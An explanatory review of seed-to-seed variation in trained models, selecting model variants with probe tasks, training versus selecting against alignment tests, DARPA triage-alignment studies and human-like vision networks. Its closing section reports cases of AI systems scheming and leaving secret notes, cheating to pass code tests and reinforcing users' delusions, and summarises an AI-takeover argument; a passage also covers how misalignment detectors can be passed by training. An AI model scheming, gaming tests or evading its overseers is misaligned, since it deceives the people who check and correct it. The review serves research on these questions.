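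Suppose the insurer trains its taxi model on old claims in which the witness always named the company with more cabs. A model that relies on the witness and a model that relies on the proportions would get the same score on those claims, but they would give different answers on the first claim in which a witness named the smaller company.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data favor the wrong cue. For example, surgeons often mark suspicious moles with ink, and one skin-cancer network learned to rely on the ink. Retraining that network with a new seed wouldn't help much, because using the ink improves its score. With underspecification, a new seed may produce an equally accurate model that uses the right cue.

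To look for underspecification, they trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 from scratch and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all from the same pre-trained starting point. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
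| Distorted contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

These tests use thousands of pictures, so a few borderline cases can't explain the larger spreads. Copies that performed well under one kind of damage were not reliably better under another, so a single stress test would be a poor guide to general robustness.

The same thing happened with networks intended for clinics. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these photographs than on the standard test. Two copies' predicted probabilities were about equally trustworthy on the four familiar camera types but not on the new one. In a similar test of a skin-condition model across skin types, most of the extra variation could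 have been sampling noise.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

BERT is a language model from Google that learns by filling in missing words. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies with different random seeds and released them so that others could check whether a finding about BERT holds for more than one copy.

In one test by Sellam and colleagues, the model reads a sentence that mentions someone by occupation and another person, and has to work out which of them "he" or "she" refers to. They measured how strongly each copy's treatment of the pronouns correlated with the actual share of women in 60 occupations. A correlation of zero would mean the copy showed no gender stereotype of this kind. Accuracy hardly varied between copies, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from a small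 classifier that they trained on top of each copy, but the pre-training seed also contributed a lot.

This much variation makes it easy to misjudge an attempted fix. When Sellam and colleagues trained the copies further on text with the pronouns swapped, the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. When they instead trained 25 new copies on such text from the start, it was 0.19. To test whether the second method was better, they repeatedly redrew their data at random and counted how often its advantage disappeared. This happened in 0.5% of draws when they redrew only the copies, 5.3% when they redrew only the occupations, and 13.2% when they redrew both, so ignoring either source of chance would have made a researcher too confident in the second method.

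D'Amour and colleagues had found similar variation in a larger version of BERT, using five pre-training seeds and 20 fine-tuning seeds for each. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples.) They also tested the five pre-trained copies on social stereotypes. The copies' scores spanned a wider range than those of the top six models on the test's public ranking, even though those six models differed in design, size and training data. If two developers' models are compared on a test like this, with one copy of each, the difference in scores could therefore be due more to their seeds than to their methods.

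### Pre-training seeds in newer language models

BERT is small and old, and people don't converse with it. *PolyPythias* covers models that generate text, with ten copies at each size trained from different random seeds. Copies of the same size got similar scores on science questions but often chose different answers. Agreement between their answers, measured with kappa, peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. Two of the ten copies at the largest size were clear outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in error during training. The copies also varied widely on tests of gender bias, but the researchers suspected that the tests were unreliable, which is also a concern with the 50 triples.

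Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities copies gave to each next word. The copies quickly became alike, then moved apart, and slowly came together again. Larger models came back together faster, and the smallest never did. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) likewise found that chance in training matters less in larger models. If the trend continues, copies of a very large model might be too similar for a choice between them to matter much. But two copies can agree closely on ordinary text and still differ on an unusual question. BiT's results on distorted contrast also show that a bigger network isn't always steadier.

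### What post-training changes

Post-training is much cheaper to repeat. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two base models, OLMo with 7 billion weights and T5 with 11 billion, and fine-tuned each three times on the same instructions with different seeds. They then tested the copies for 32 cognitive biases. A score of 0 means no bias, 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction, and a negative score is a bias in the opposite direction. These are some of the results, including several of the most variable:

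| Model and test | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| OLMo, preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, hindsight bias | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| OLMo, accuracy on a general knowledge test | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| T5, favouring one's own group | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5, accuracy on a general knowledge test | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

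One OLMo copy has twice the framing effect of another, but a developer who looked only at their knowledge scores would see no reason to prefer either. Most of the 32 biases varied less between copies than the framing effect did. On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between copies than scores on individual subjects in the knowledge test did, and Itzhak and colleagues call the variation moderate.

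They also swapped the two models' instruction data. The models' biases then depended more on the base model than on the instructions, and the same was true of six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pre-training. But the biases formed only weak groups, scoring about 0.10 when grouped by base model and 0.03 when grouped by instructions, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so pre-training data may not be the only cause. They used one copy of each base model, so the experiment can't show what effect a new pre-training seed would have had.

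Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied both the pre-training and post-training seeds in 150 models with a billion weights each. Changing the post-training seed barely affected which harmful prompts a model refused (a correlation of 0.98 between copies), but changing the pre-training seed had a noticeable effect (0.81). Post-training seeds seem to have mattered more for some of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured, possibly because developers train models directly on what to refuse but not on how to react to framing.

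The method of post-training can change how a model answers even when the data stay the same. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of answers that came from each group. All the models first learned to imitate the answers. Some then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, some from rewards for answers they had produced themselves, and some from both, in either order. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models gave more one-sided answers than their data contained. They exaggerated least when the pairs came before the rewards, and considerably more in the reverse order. The sequence of methods made more difference than the choice of base model or survey groups.

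Liu and colleagues also found that models with a similar final leaning could differ in how easily their answers shifted. In one of their attempts to shift the answers of Republican-leaning models, those that had leaned that way since the first stage changed 2% of their answers, while those that had started out neutral changed 10%. The categories were broad, so the first group may simply have leaned further. Still, a probe task that measures only the direction of a leaning would miss this difference.

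The checkpoint where post-training starts can also matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model learned differently from exactly the same practice answers with the same random rewards.

### Why the evidence runs out

Large training runs are expensive, so researchers seldom repeat them. The biggest models in *PolyPythias* have 410 million weights. Another team trained ten copies of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model but didn't release them. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a 1.3-billion-weight model. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between runs, even when they all used the data in the same order. GPT-3, now an old model, has more than 100 times as many weights as the model in that study.

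Even researchers who check for the effect of the seed usually do so only on a small scale. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of how to clean web text for training, uses five seeds at its smallest model size and describes this as common practice. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) relies on single runs for its main results and adds a check with three seeds. In that check, the standard model's average score varied by only half a point. On a grammar test, its score varied by 1.6 points, and the method under study looked slightly harmful with one seed and slightly helpful with another.

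Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider an experiment like theirs infeasible for the most advanced models. But developers already save checkpoints of their large models, and could run probe tasks on those without paying for another training run. The later checkpoints may differ little from one another, since in *PolyPythias* a model's answers came steadily closer to its final ones as training went on.

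## How would you choose the variant that reasons as intended?

Companies already have to choose between nearly equal versions of their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company usually ends development with several candidates that differ in post-training or settings. Each is slightly better at different tasks, but all are about as good overall, so a clear lead on a public ranking can decide which one the company releases. The proposal is to use probe tasks to choose instead.

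Ritter and colleagues saw selection by seed or checkpoint as a fallback for when new training data would cost too much and changing the design would not suppress the bias. They call it zeroth-order optimisation, a search that compares results without working out how to adjust the weights. Selection might work for shape bias because ordinary training doesn't aim at any particular level of it.

For the insurer with the taxi claims, the procedure might go like this:

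1. Write down the target before testing anything. If the only evidence is one witness and the sizes of the two fleets, the system should ask for repair records. If the records are already in the file, it should decide the claim. Changing a company's name should make no difference. The insurer also fixes the scoring rule and the lead a variant needs to win.
2. Produce candidates, say 15 copies of one base model, each post-trained with a different seed.
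3. Drop any copy that falls below a set standard on ordinary claims.
4. Give the remaining copies several hundred probe items and score them against the target.
5. Choose the best copy, but keep everyone's scores.
6. Test the winner once on new material in a different form, such as transcripts of phone calls about damaged parcels. Test a randomly chosen survivor of step 3 as well.

The ability check comes first because a copy that can't follow a claim may keep asking for more records and so look careful. The last step compares the winner with a random survivor because, if the two do equally well, the selection achieved nothing.

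Nobody seems to have published results from running the whole procedure on a set of equally trained models, but the figures for shape bias give a rough idea of how much it could help.

### The best of 15

If you draw 15 values at random from a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The 15 image networks that Ritter and colleagues trained had a mean shape bias of 0.628 on the laboratory pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The expected score of the best copy is therefore

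$$0.628+1.74\times 0.049\approx 0.713$$

On a test of 50 triples, that is about 36 choices by shape instead of 31.

Would the winner keep this lead on 50 new triples? Probably not all of it. With 50 items, luck alone would give identical copies a standard deviation of about 0.068, and the best of 15 such copies would be expected to score about 0.746, which is further ahead than the best of the real ones. In general,

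$$\text{lead on new items}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{real}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{real}}+\sigma^2_{\text{luck}}}\times\text{lead on old items}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ is the spread of the copies' true tendencies and $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ is the spread that comes from using a limited number of items. If half the observed variance were real, the winner would score about 0.67 on new triples. If none of it were, the winner would fall back to 0.628. Since luck alone could produce more than the observed spread, the simplest estimate of the real part is zero.

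That estimate is too pessimistic if some triples are much easier to predict than others. All the copies saw the same triples, so suppose every copy chose shape on 25 of them and colour on 12, and the other 13 were toss-ups. The mean would still be about 0.63, but luck would produce a standard deviation of only 0.036, and we would expect the winner to keep nearly half its lead.

On the other hand, the 50 triples contain only ten sets of objects, so a lead of four triples could come from a single set that one copy happened to treat differently. The spread of 0.049 is also uncertain, because it comes from only 15 copies. If their tendencies follow a bell curve, the true spread could be from about 0.036 to 0.077.

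More test items would help a lot. With 1,000 unrelated triples, the standard deviation due to luck would fall to about 0.015. If the copies' real spread was 0.049, the winner would then keep about 91% of its lead.

The pictures from the web have a different problem, which is that they make the test too easy for a developer to find the copy with the strongest shape bias. Across 30 triples, the mean shape bias was 0.958, with a standard deviation of 0.037. The same calculation puts the best copy at 1.02, above the maximum of 1. A typical copy chose colour on only one triple. If all 15 copies had the same tendency, you would expect about four to get perfect scores, and the standard deviation would be 0.037, just as observed.

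Training more copies helps only modestly. The best of 100 copies scores on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so going from 15 copies to 100 would raise the expected top score from 0.713 to 0.751, before any allowance for luck. A hundred checkpoints from one run would offer much less choice than 100 separate copies.

### Lucky scores and narrow tricks

Picking the variant with the best score can mislead. One example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine the models' ranking. Singh and colleagues found that the site let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

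Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

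The lead researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes in the ranking, and they tested only one identical pair. But the bias doesn't depend on their experiment, because if scores contain any luck, the highest of several will on average be higher than a single score from the same group.

A larger test makes a lucky score less likely, but a copy can still pass it with a narrow trick. Suppose every probe item the insurer wrote contains the word "witness", and one copy has learned to ask for repair records whenever it reads that word. It could score 100%, while a copy that weighs the evidence might make a few mistakes and score 95%. The insurer would choose the wrong copy, and ten thousand more items of the same kind would only make the insurer more confident in that choice. The more copies the insurer tries, the more likely it is that one of them has such a trick.

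### How a test wears out

A held-out test protects the developer only if it isn't used to select the variant. Suppose an unsuitable variant has a 10% chance of passing the insurer's final test. If the winner fails and the insurer tries the runner-up, then the next one, the chance that at least one of ten unsuitable variants passes is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If the insurer also uses the failures to decide how to train the next batch, the final test has become part of development and the insurer needs a new one.

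Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of losing variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once (they suggest three as an example). Both rules would also suit a developer's own tests. With all the scores, an outsider can at least work out how much of a winner's lead could be due to luck.

Adding a second test can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows why with a worked example about AIs that may or may not have the aims their designers intended. The same arithmetic applies to intended reasoning. Say 10% of variants reason as intended, and a test passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 variants, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass, so a variant that passes has a 50% chance of being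 good.

If those 180 variants then take a second test that is equally accurate but has unrelated errors, 81 of the good ones and 9 of the bad ones will pass, which raises the chance that a passing variant is good to 90%. But if the 90 bad ones passed the first test by a trick that also works on the second, they will all pass again. This is the reason for changing the form of the final test as well as its items.

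More tests cannot make up for a lack of good candidates. In the post's pessimistic case, 1% of AIs are good and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, so an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Testing also cannot correct a badly chosen target.

The final test can also be too different from the first. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of deception, cheating on tasks, factual accuracy and similar matters. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.11. If the same correlation held among variants of one model, a variant 1.74 standard deviations above average on one test would be only about 0.19 above average on another. So when a winner fails a very different test, the developer can't tell whether its first score came from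 a trick or the two tests measure different things. The phone transcripts in the insurer's final test should look nothing like taxi claims, but the right response should still depend on the same kind of evidence.

### Selecting or training

The insurer could instead train the model directly on the target, rewarding it for asking for repair records at the right moments. The insurer then wouldn't have to wait for a suitable copy to turn up by chance.

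Training on a test may find the easiest way to pass it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical test that is easy to get around, because a small change to the weights of any bad model that fails would produce a bad model that passes. Training would probably make that change. Nearly every model would then pass, and one that passed would still have only a 10% chance of being good, compared with 50% if the test were used only for selection. The post concludes that training on such a test is doomed but that selecting with it is a good idea.

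This works cleanly only if the developer draws finished models at random and accepts the first one that passes. But developers normally want the highest score and use earlier results to decide what to try next. The post acknowledges this but says the resulting problem should be much milder than with training. Its evidence is general experience in machine learning, where developers routinely use a separate set of test data to choose models and overfit to it less than to the training data.

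A reply on the same site, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training can spoil the test and still give the better result. What matters is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{odds that a passing model is good}=\text{odds before the test}\times\frac{\text{pass rate of good models}}{\text{pass rate of bad models}}$$

Selection relies on the test's ability to tell good models from bad ones, while training may raise the share of models that are good. Suppose training on the insurer's target made 60% of models good but also made every bad one pass the test. The test would then be worthless, yet a model would have a 60% chance of being good, compared with 50% under selection. Experiments are needed to find out whether training raises the share of good models that much.

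The reply also brings up cost. In the original example only 18% of models pass, so the developer would train five or six on average to get one. That is affordable for post-training runs on a small model but not for the $10 billion runs discussed in the reply. The candidates also aren't independent, because models made with the same recipe share its faults. If nine have failed, the tenth will probably fail too. The reply recommends using the failures to find out which training ideas to abandon, which seems to me the most practical point in the exchange.

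Jagadeesh and colleagues found some evidence that training a model in desirable traits carries over to other tests. They described fifteen such traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate conversations to test them in twelve fields, each with its own marking criteria. They then trained a model with rewards, using these conversations for 5% of the training data, and compared it with a baseline trained on only the usual data with the same amount of computing. On new conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independently built tests and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

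Selection can't produce a model better than the best candidate. The main result compares one trained model with one baseline, and running 53 tests on the same pair doesn't show how much the results would have changed with a new seed. The marking criteria also reward what a good answer contains, which isn't quite the same as how the model arrived at it.

Training can also produce narrow gains. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Training on human choices carries the same risk, as the arguments over Centaur showed.

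The two methods combine well. The insurer could train on one set of claims, choose between the resulting copies with a second, and keep a third for the final test. It would lose the benefit if all three sets came from the same template.

### In the Moment

*In the Moment*, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), applies part of this procedure to life-and-death decisions. It investigates whether, in fields where experts disagree, people are more willing to delegate to an AI that decides as they do. Most of the work so far concerns triage, or deciding which injured people to treat first. Researchers measure how a person makes such decisions, set up an AI to match, and ask whether the person would delegate to it. The AI is meant to decide as a trusted person does, so reasoning as intended here means reasoning like that person.

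The programme's language models get their priorities mainly from prompts. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used 62 triage scenarios to test six attributes, including risk aversion, fairness and moral desert (giving priority to patients who have behaved well). *ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for steering models with prompts, gives an example in which a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The ordinary model treats the thief first, but with a prompt favouring moral desert it treats the other patient first.

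Hu and colleagues asked each model to act out both a high and a low level of every attribute. In the most elaborate version, they took five answers under the "high" prompt and five under the "low" prompt. When the target was high, they counted the "high" answers in favor of each option and the "low" answers against it, and they did the reverse when the target was low. The table shows how often the models made the choice that fitted the target, averaged over high and low targets.

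| Model | No steering | Prompt describing the attribute | Prompt and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 50% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 50% | 48% | 48% |

The first column is always 50%, because a choice that misses the high target hits the low one. Steering clearly worked for three of these small, now very old models and failed for the fourth. However, the scenario writers decided which choice represented which attribute and meant the connection to be obvious, so the scores measure how well a model follows a description, which is easier than matching a particular medic.

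Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, tried to match an AI to real people. They focused on how strongly someone tries to save the most lives and how strongly someone favours patients likely to recover a good quality of life. They turned each person's answers into a curve showing how often the person leaned each way, and compared it with the AI's curve. Participants then read the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, without knowing that any were AI, and rated how much they trusted them.

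Before the main studies, the team tested its scoring method on AI decisions designed to match the target perfectly. When the target was a single number, these decisions typically scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, so the team switched to curves as targets. A developer could run the same test on a probe task by writing a simple program that follows the target exactly and checking that it gets a perfect score.

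In the first full trial, with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, a closer match did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues then made the scenarios clearer, added a measure of how badly each patient was hurt, and showed participants the options the AI had rejected. In the next study, the match predicted trust and willingness to delegate for saving lives, but not reliably for quality of life. Finally, they scored the attributes in the same data a new way, based on how a separate group of people had answered, and found that the match predicted trust for both.

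The new score may well be better. Cohn and colleagues had estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in the first trial and only six in the next, so the old scores must have been noisy. However, a researcher who revises the score after seeing the results gets several chances to find a link, just as a developer with several variants gets several chances at a high score. Testing new participants with a scoring method fixed in advance would provide much stronger evidence.

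A later evaluation did use new participants, as well as different attributes. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff. The attributes included how much a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit and how much the medic avoids personal danger. For each participant, the team picked the AI targets that matched that person most and least closely. This is the closest the programme comes to selection, although the team chose between settings, not trained copies.

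The match correlated with trust at about 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Yet when participants had to choose between the matched AI and an ordinary one, they chose the matched AI 85% of the time. Both can be true because even a slight preference can decide a choice between two options. The results suggest that the match matters when people compare systems directly, but that their trust in a decision-maker depends mostly on other things.

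Civilians reacted similarly. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 people with no medical training saw AI decisions that agreed or disagreed with their own. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Explanations helped mostly when people already agreed with the AI.

More results should follow. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, but its March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gave no findings. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the DARPA contractor Kitware, describes a second phase that extends the work to cybersecurity.

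The main weakness of this evidence for choosing a model is that it measures trust, and people may be happy to delegate to a system that shares their mistakes. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people already tend to trust AI too much in grave decisions, and that a well-designed system should sometimes counteract this. A medic who favours casualties from their own unit might gladly delegate to an AI that does the same, and the army might have good reason to forbid it.

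A close match may not be necessary. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* analyzes when it is rational to delegate to an agent whose values, accuracy and range of possible actions are uncertain. Trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires an almost perfect match in values. For a specific kind of problem, though, delegating can be the best choice despite a considerable mismatch, if the agent is accurate enough or can do things the person can't. By that reasoning, a medic might do better with an AI whose priorities differ somewhat from their own if it is much better at judging who will survive.

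## Do systems that judge like people generalise better or behave more safely?

Developers who prefer a human-like model usually hope that it will either generalise better (keep working on inputs unlike its training data) or behave more safely (for instance, by not deceiving users or resisting correction). Researchers have directly tested whether human-like models generalise better, mostly using networks that classify pictures, but the case for safety relies much more on argument.

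### Human-like vision networks and unusual pictures

A vision network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can check whether pictures that people rate as similar also have similar representations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) did this for 491 networks in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, using over 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people. They also measured how well each network learned new categories from a few examples and how well it handled unusual pictures.

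They started from a theory of learning by comparison. A teacher describes an unfamiliar object to a student, but only with answers such as "it is more like a cup than a hammer". If the two agree about every comparison, each answer carries one full bit of information. If they agree on only a share $p$ of comparisons, the useful information per answer falls to

$$C=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With 90% agreement, $C$ is about 0.53, so the student needs 1.9 times as many answers. With 70% agreement it needs 8.4 times as many, and with 50% the answers carry no information. At 10% agreement it again needs only 1.9 times as many, because a student who knows that most answers are the wrong way round can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U shape, in which networks with very high or very low human-likeness learn better from few examples than those in between.

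Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that networks whose similarity judgements agreed most or least with people's learned better from few examples than networks in between. They found a similar pattern on pictures that networks often misclassify. The table shows average accuracy for three groups of five networks, sorted by how well their similarity judgements correlated with people's.

| Pictures | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
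|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and statues of familiar things | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Two other measures of similarity put the groups in the same order, though the human-like networks lead by less. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary, since some very unhuman networks also did well. They suggest that a developer who can't get a close match may do better not to try, because a partly successful attempt could leave the network only moderately human-like.

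The theory may not explain the left side of the U. It requires networks that disagree with people on more than half of comparisons, but the analysis measured how far each network was from the average network, which could agree with people on well over half. Every network in one family, BEiT, had very low human-likeness and learned well from few examples, so the designs of particular families may explain some of the pattern.

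The table also exaggerates the benefit, because the groups may differ in ordinary accuracy too. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for ordinary accuracy, a network's distance from average human-likeness correlated with its accuracy on the difficult pictures at only 0.11 to 0.24, which explains at most 6% of the variation. Distance explained about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example, but the link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had rated.

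The word "sufficient" also suggests that making a network more human-like would improve it. A comparison of already trained networks can't establish that, because whatever made some of them human-like may also have made them robust.

### Training networks on human judgements

A team led by Google DeepMind tried changing the networks instead. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in Nature in November 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained them on people's odd-one-out choices among three pictures. An accompanying article, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision networks choose the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

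The main obstacle was a shortage of pictures. People had made millions of odd-one-out choices, but about only a few thousand pictures, and a powerful network trained directly on so few soon memorises them and loses earlier skills. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had found that a simple linear adjustment to a network's representations could bring its choices much closer to people's, even on new pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues built on this in three steps:

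1. They froze a large vision network and trained a small adapter on top of it to match the human choices. The adapter learned how divided people were about each triplet as well as which answer they preferred.
2. They used this "teacher" to judge millions of new triplets drawn from about a million other pictures. Each triplet had two pictures from one cluster of similar things and one from another cluster.
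3. They trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving their weights far from where they had started.

On test triplets, the teacher made the human choice 61.7% of the time, against a noise ceiling of about 66.7%.

The team collected new judgements from 473 people to test the student models. Some triplets contained very different things, some contained members of one category, and some tested the boundary between categories. Random guessing would score 33%.

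| Triplets | Networks before training | Networks after training | One person against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Members of one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The students could beat the human figure because the test compared their choices with the majority's, and a good model of the average person can predict the majority better than one individual does. Their uncertainty also became more human-like. On triplets of very different things, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and about 0.5 after.

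The students also improved at ordinary tasks. When they learned each category from one labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one network became 2.7 times as accurate on pictures of pets. All the networks improved on the photographs that fool most networks, by up to 9.5 percentage points. They also improved on tests in which a classifier learns a category from some of its varieties and is then shown others. Muttenthaler and colleagues say these gains are comparable to those from methods designed for robustness.

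One network's representations of lizards illustrate why this might work. They were originally close to those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after training they were closer to those of other animals. If the network is now given a lizard as its only example of an animal, it is much more likely than before to recognise that a dog is also an animal.

### Is it the human-likeness that helps?

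This is the best evidence that making a network more human-like can improve it, but the human judgements may not explain all of the improvement. The teacher was a large, capable network, and a student might gain from copying it even without the adapter. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared one of their students with a version trained without the human alignment. Where the two disagreed, every participant sided more often with the human-aligned student. The human data therefore clearly changed the students' judgements, but this result doesn't show where the extra robustness came from. A direct test would be to train students on the same teacher with and without its adapter and compare their accuracy on the difficult pictures.

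Shape bias presents a similar problem. Suppose a developer repaints the training pictures in many artistic styles, and the network then relies more on shape and also copes better with blur. Relying on shape may have made it more robust, or the varied pictures may have caused both changes separately. Comparing copies of a network that differ only in random seed would be a fairer test, because they all learn from the same pictures. Such copies vary in shape bias and in accuracy on damaged pictures, so a researcher could check whether the copies that rely more on shape are also more robust.

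The tests also favour human categories. People decided that a lizard and a dog are both animals, so a network that groups things as people do has an advantage when the test asks for animals. That advantage is a real benefit if the job is to sort pictures for people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that they assumed tasks that people designed or can easily solve. For a problem such as protein folding, they say, the network should match the laws of physics instead.

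Grouping pictures is also very different from making decisions. People are very good at recognising animals but rather bad at the taxi puzzle. A language model trained to match their answers to that puzzle would learn to neglect how common blue cabs are, so we would expect it to do worse in a new city with a different proportion of them. Muttenthaler and colleagues concede that a perfect match with people may be undesirable because human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions.

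### Why a strange mind might be dangerous

The argument that human-like systems are safer starts from the fact that tests can't cover every situation. Suppose the insurer tells its claims system not to mislead claimants, and in thousands of tests the system never states anything false. Then it handles a claim from someone who plainly doesn't know that their right to appeal expires tomorrow. An honest clerk would mention the deadline, but a system that had learned only to avoid false statements could pass all those tests and still not mention it.

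The argument starts from the fact that developers can test a system in only some situations, so more than one rule could explain the behaviour they see. People can usually guess how another person would extend a rule to a new case, because they share most of the relevant concepts. If an AI uses those concepts too, its developers can make similar guesses about it. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere when the AI uses different concepts, so such a system is riskier.

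Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who disagrees with them, set out their argument in a December 2025 talk roughly as follows:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most like is one that people would consider worthless.
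3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and create a world that is worthless to people.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect, so this argument doesn't require the AIs to hate anyone.

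Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and for most of prehistory the drives it produced served that end well enough. Birth control then let people satisfy those drives without having children. On the book's website, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that we should expect helpful behaviour in ordinary conditions both from an AI that wants to help and from one with odd drives that usually coincide with helping. Telling them apart requires looking at unusual conditions, and the page lists worrying cases from 2025 and earlier. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and left itself secret notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated to pass tests of its code. ChatGPT reinforced some users' delusions even though, when asked in the abstract, it would describe doing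 so as harmful.

Another page there, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares take little comfort from the rarity of such cases. A superintelligent AI would have so many new options that nearly every choice it faced would be unlike its training, much as nearly all the food in a modern shop would have seemed extreme to our ancestors. The best solution to a problem also tends to push something to an extreme, and people can lose what matters to them if the AI's goal leaves it out.

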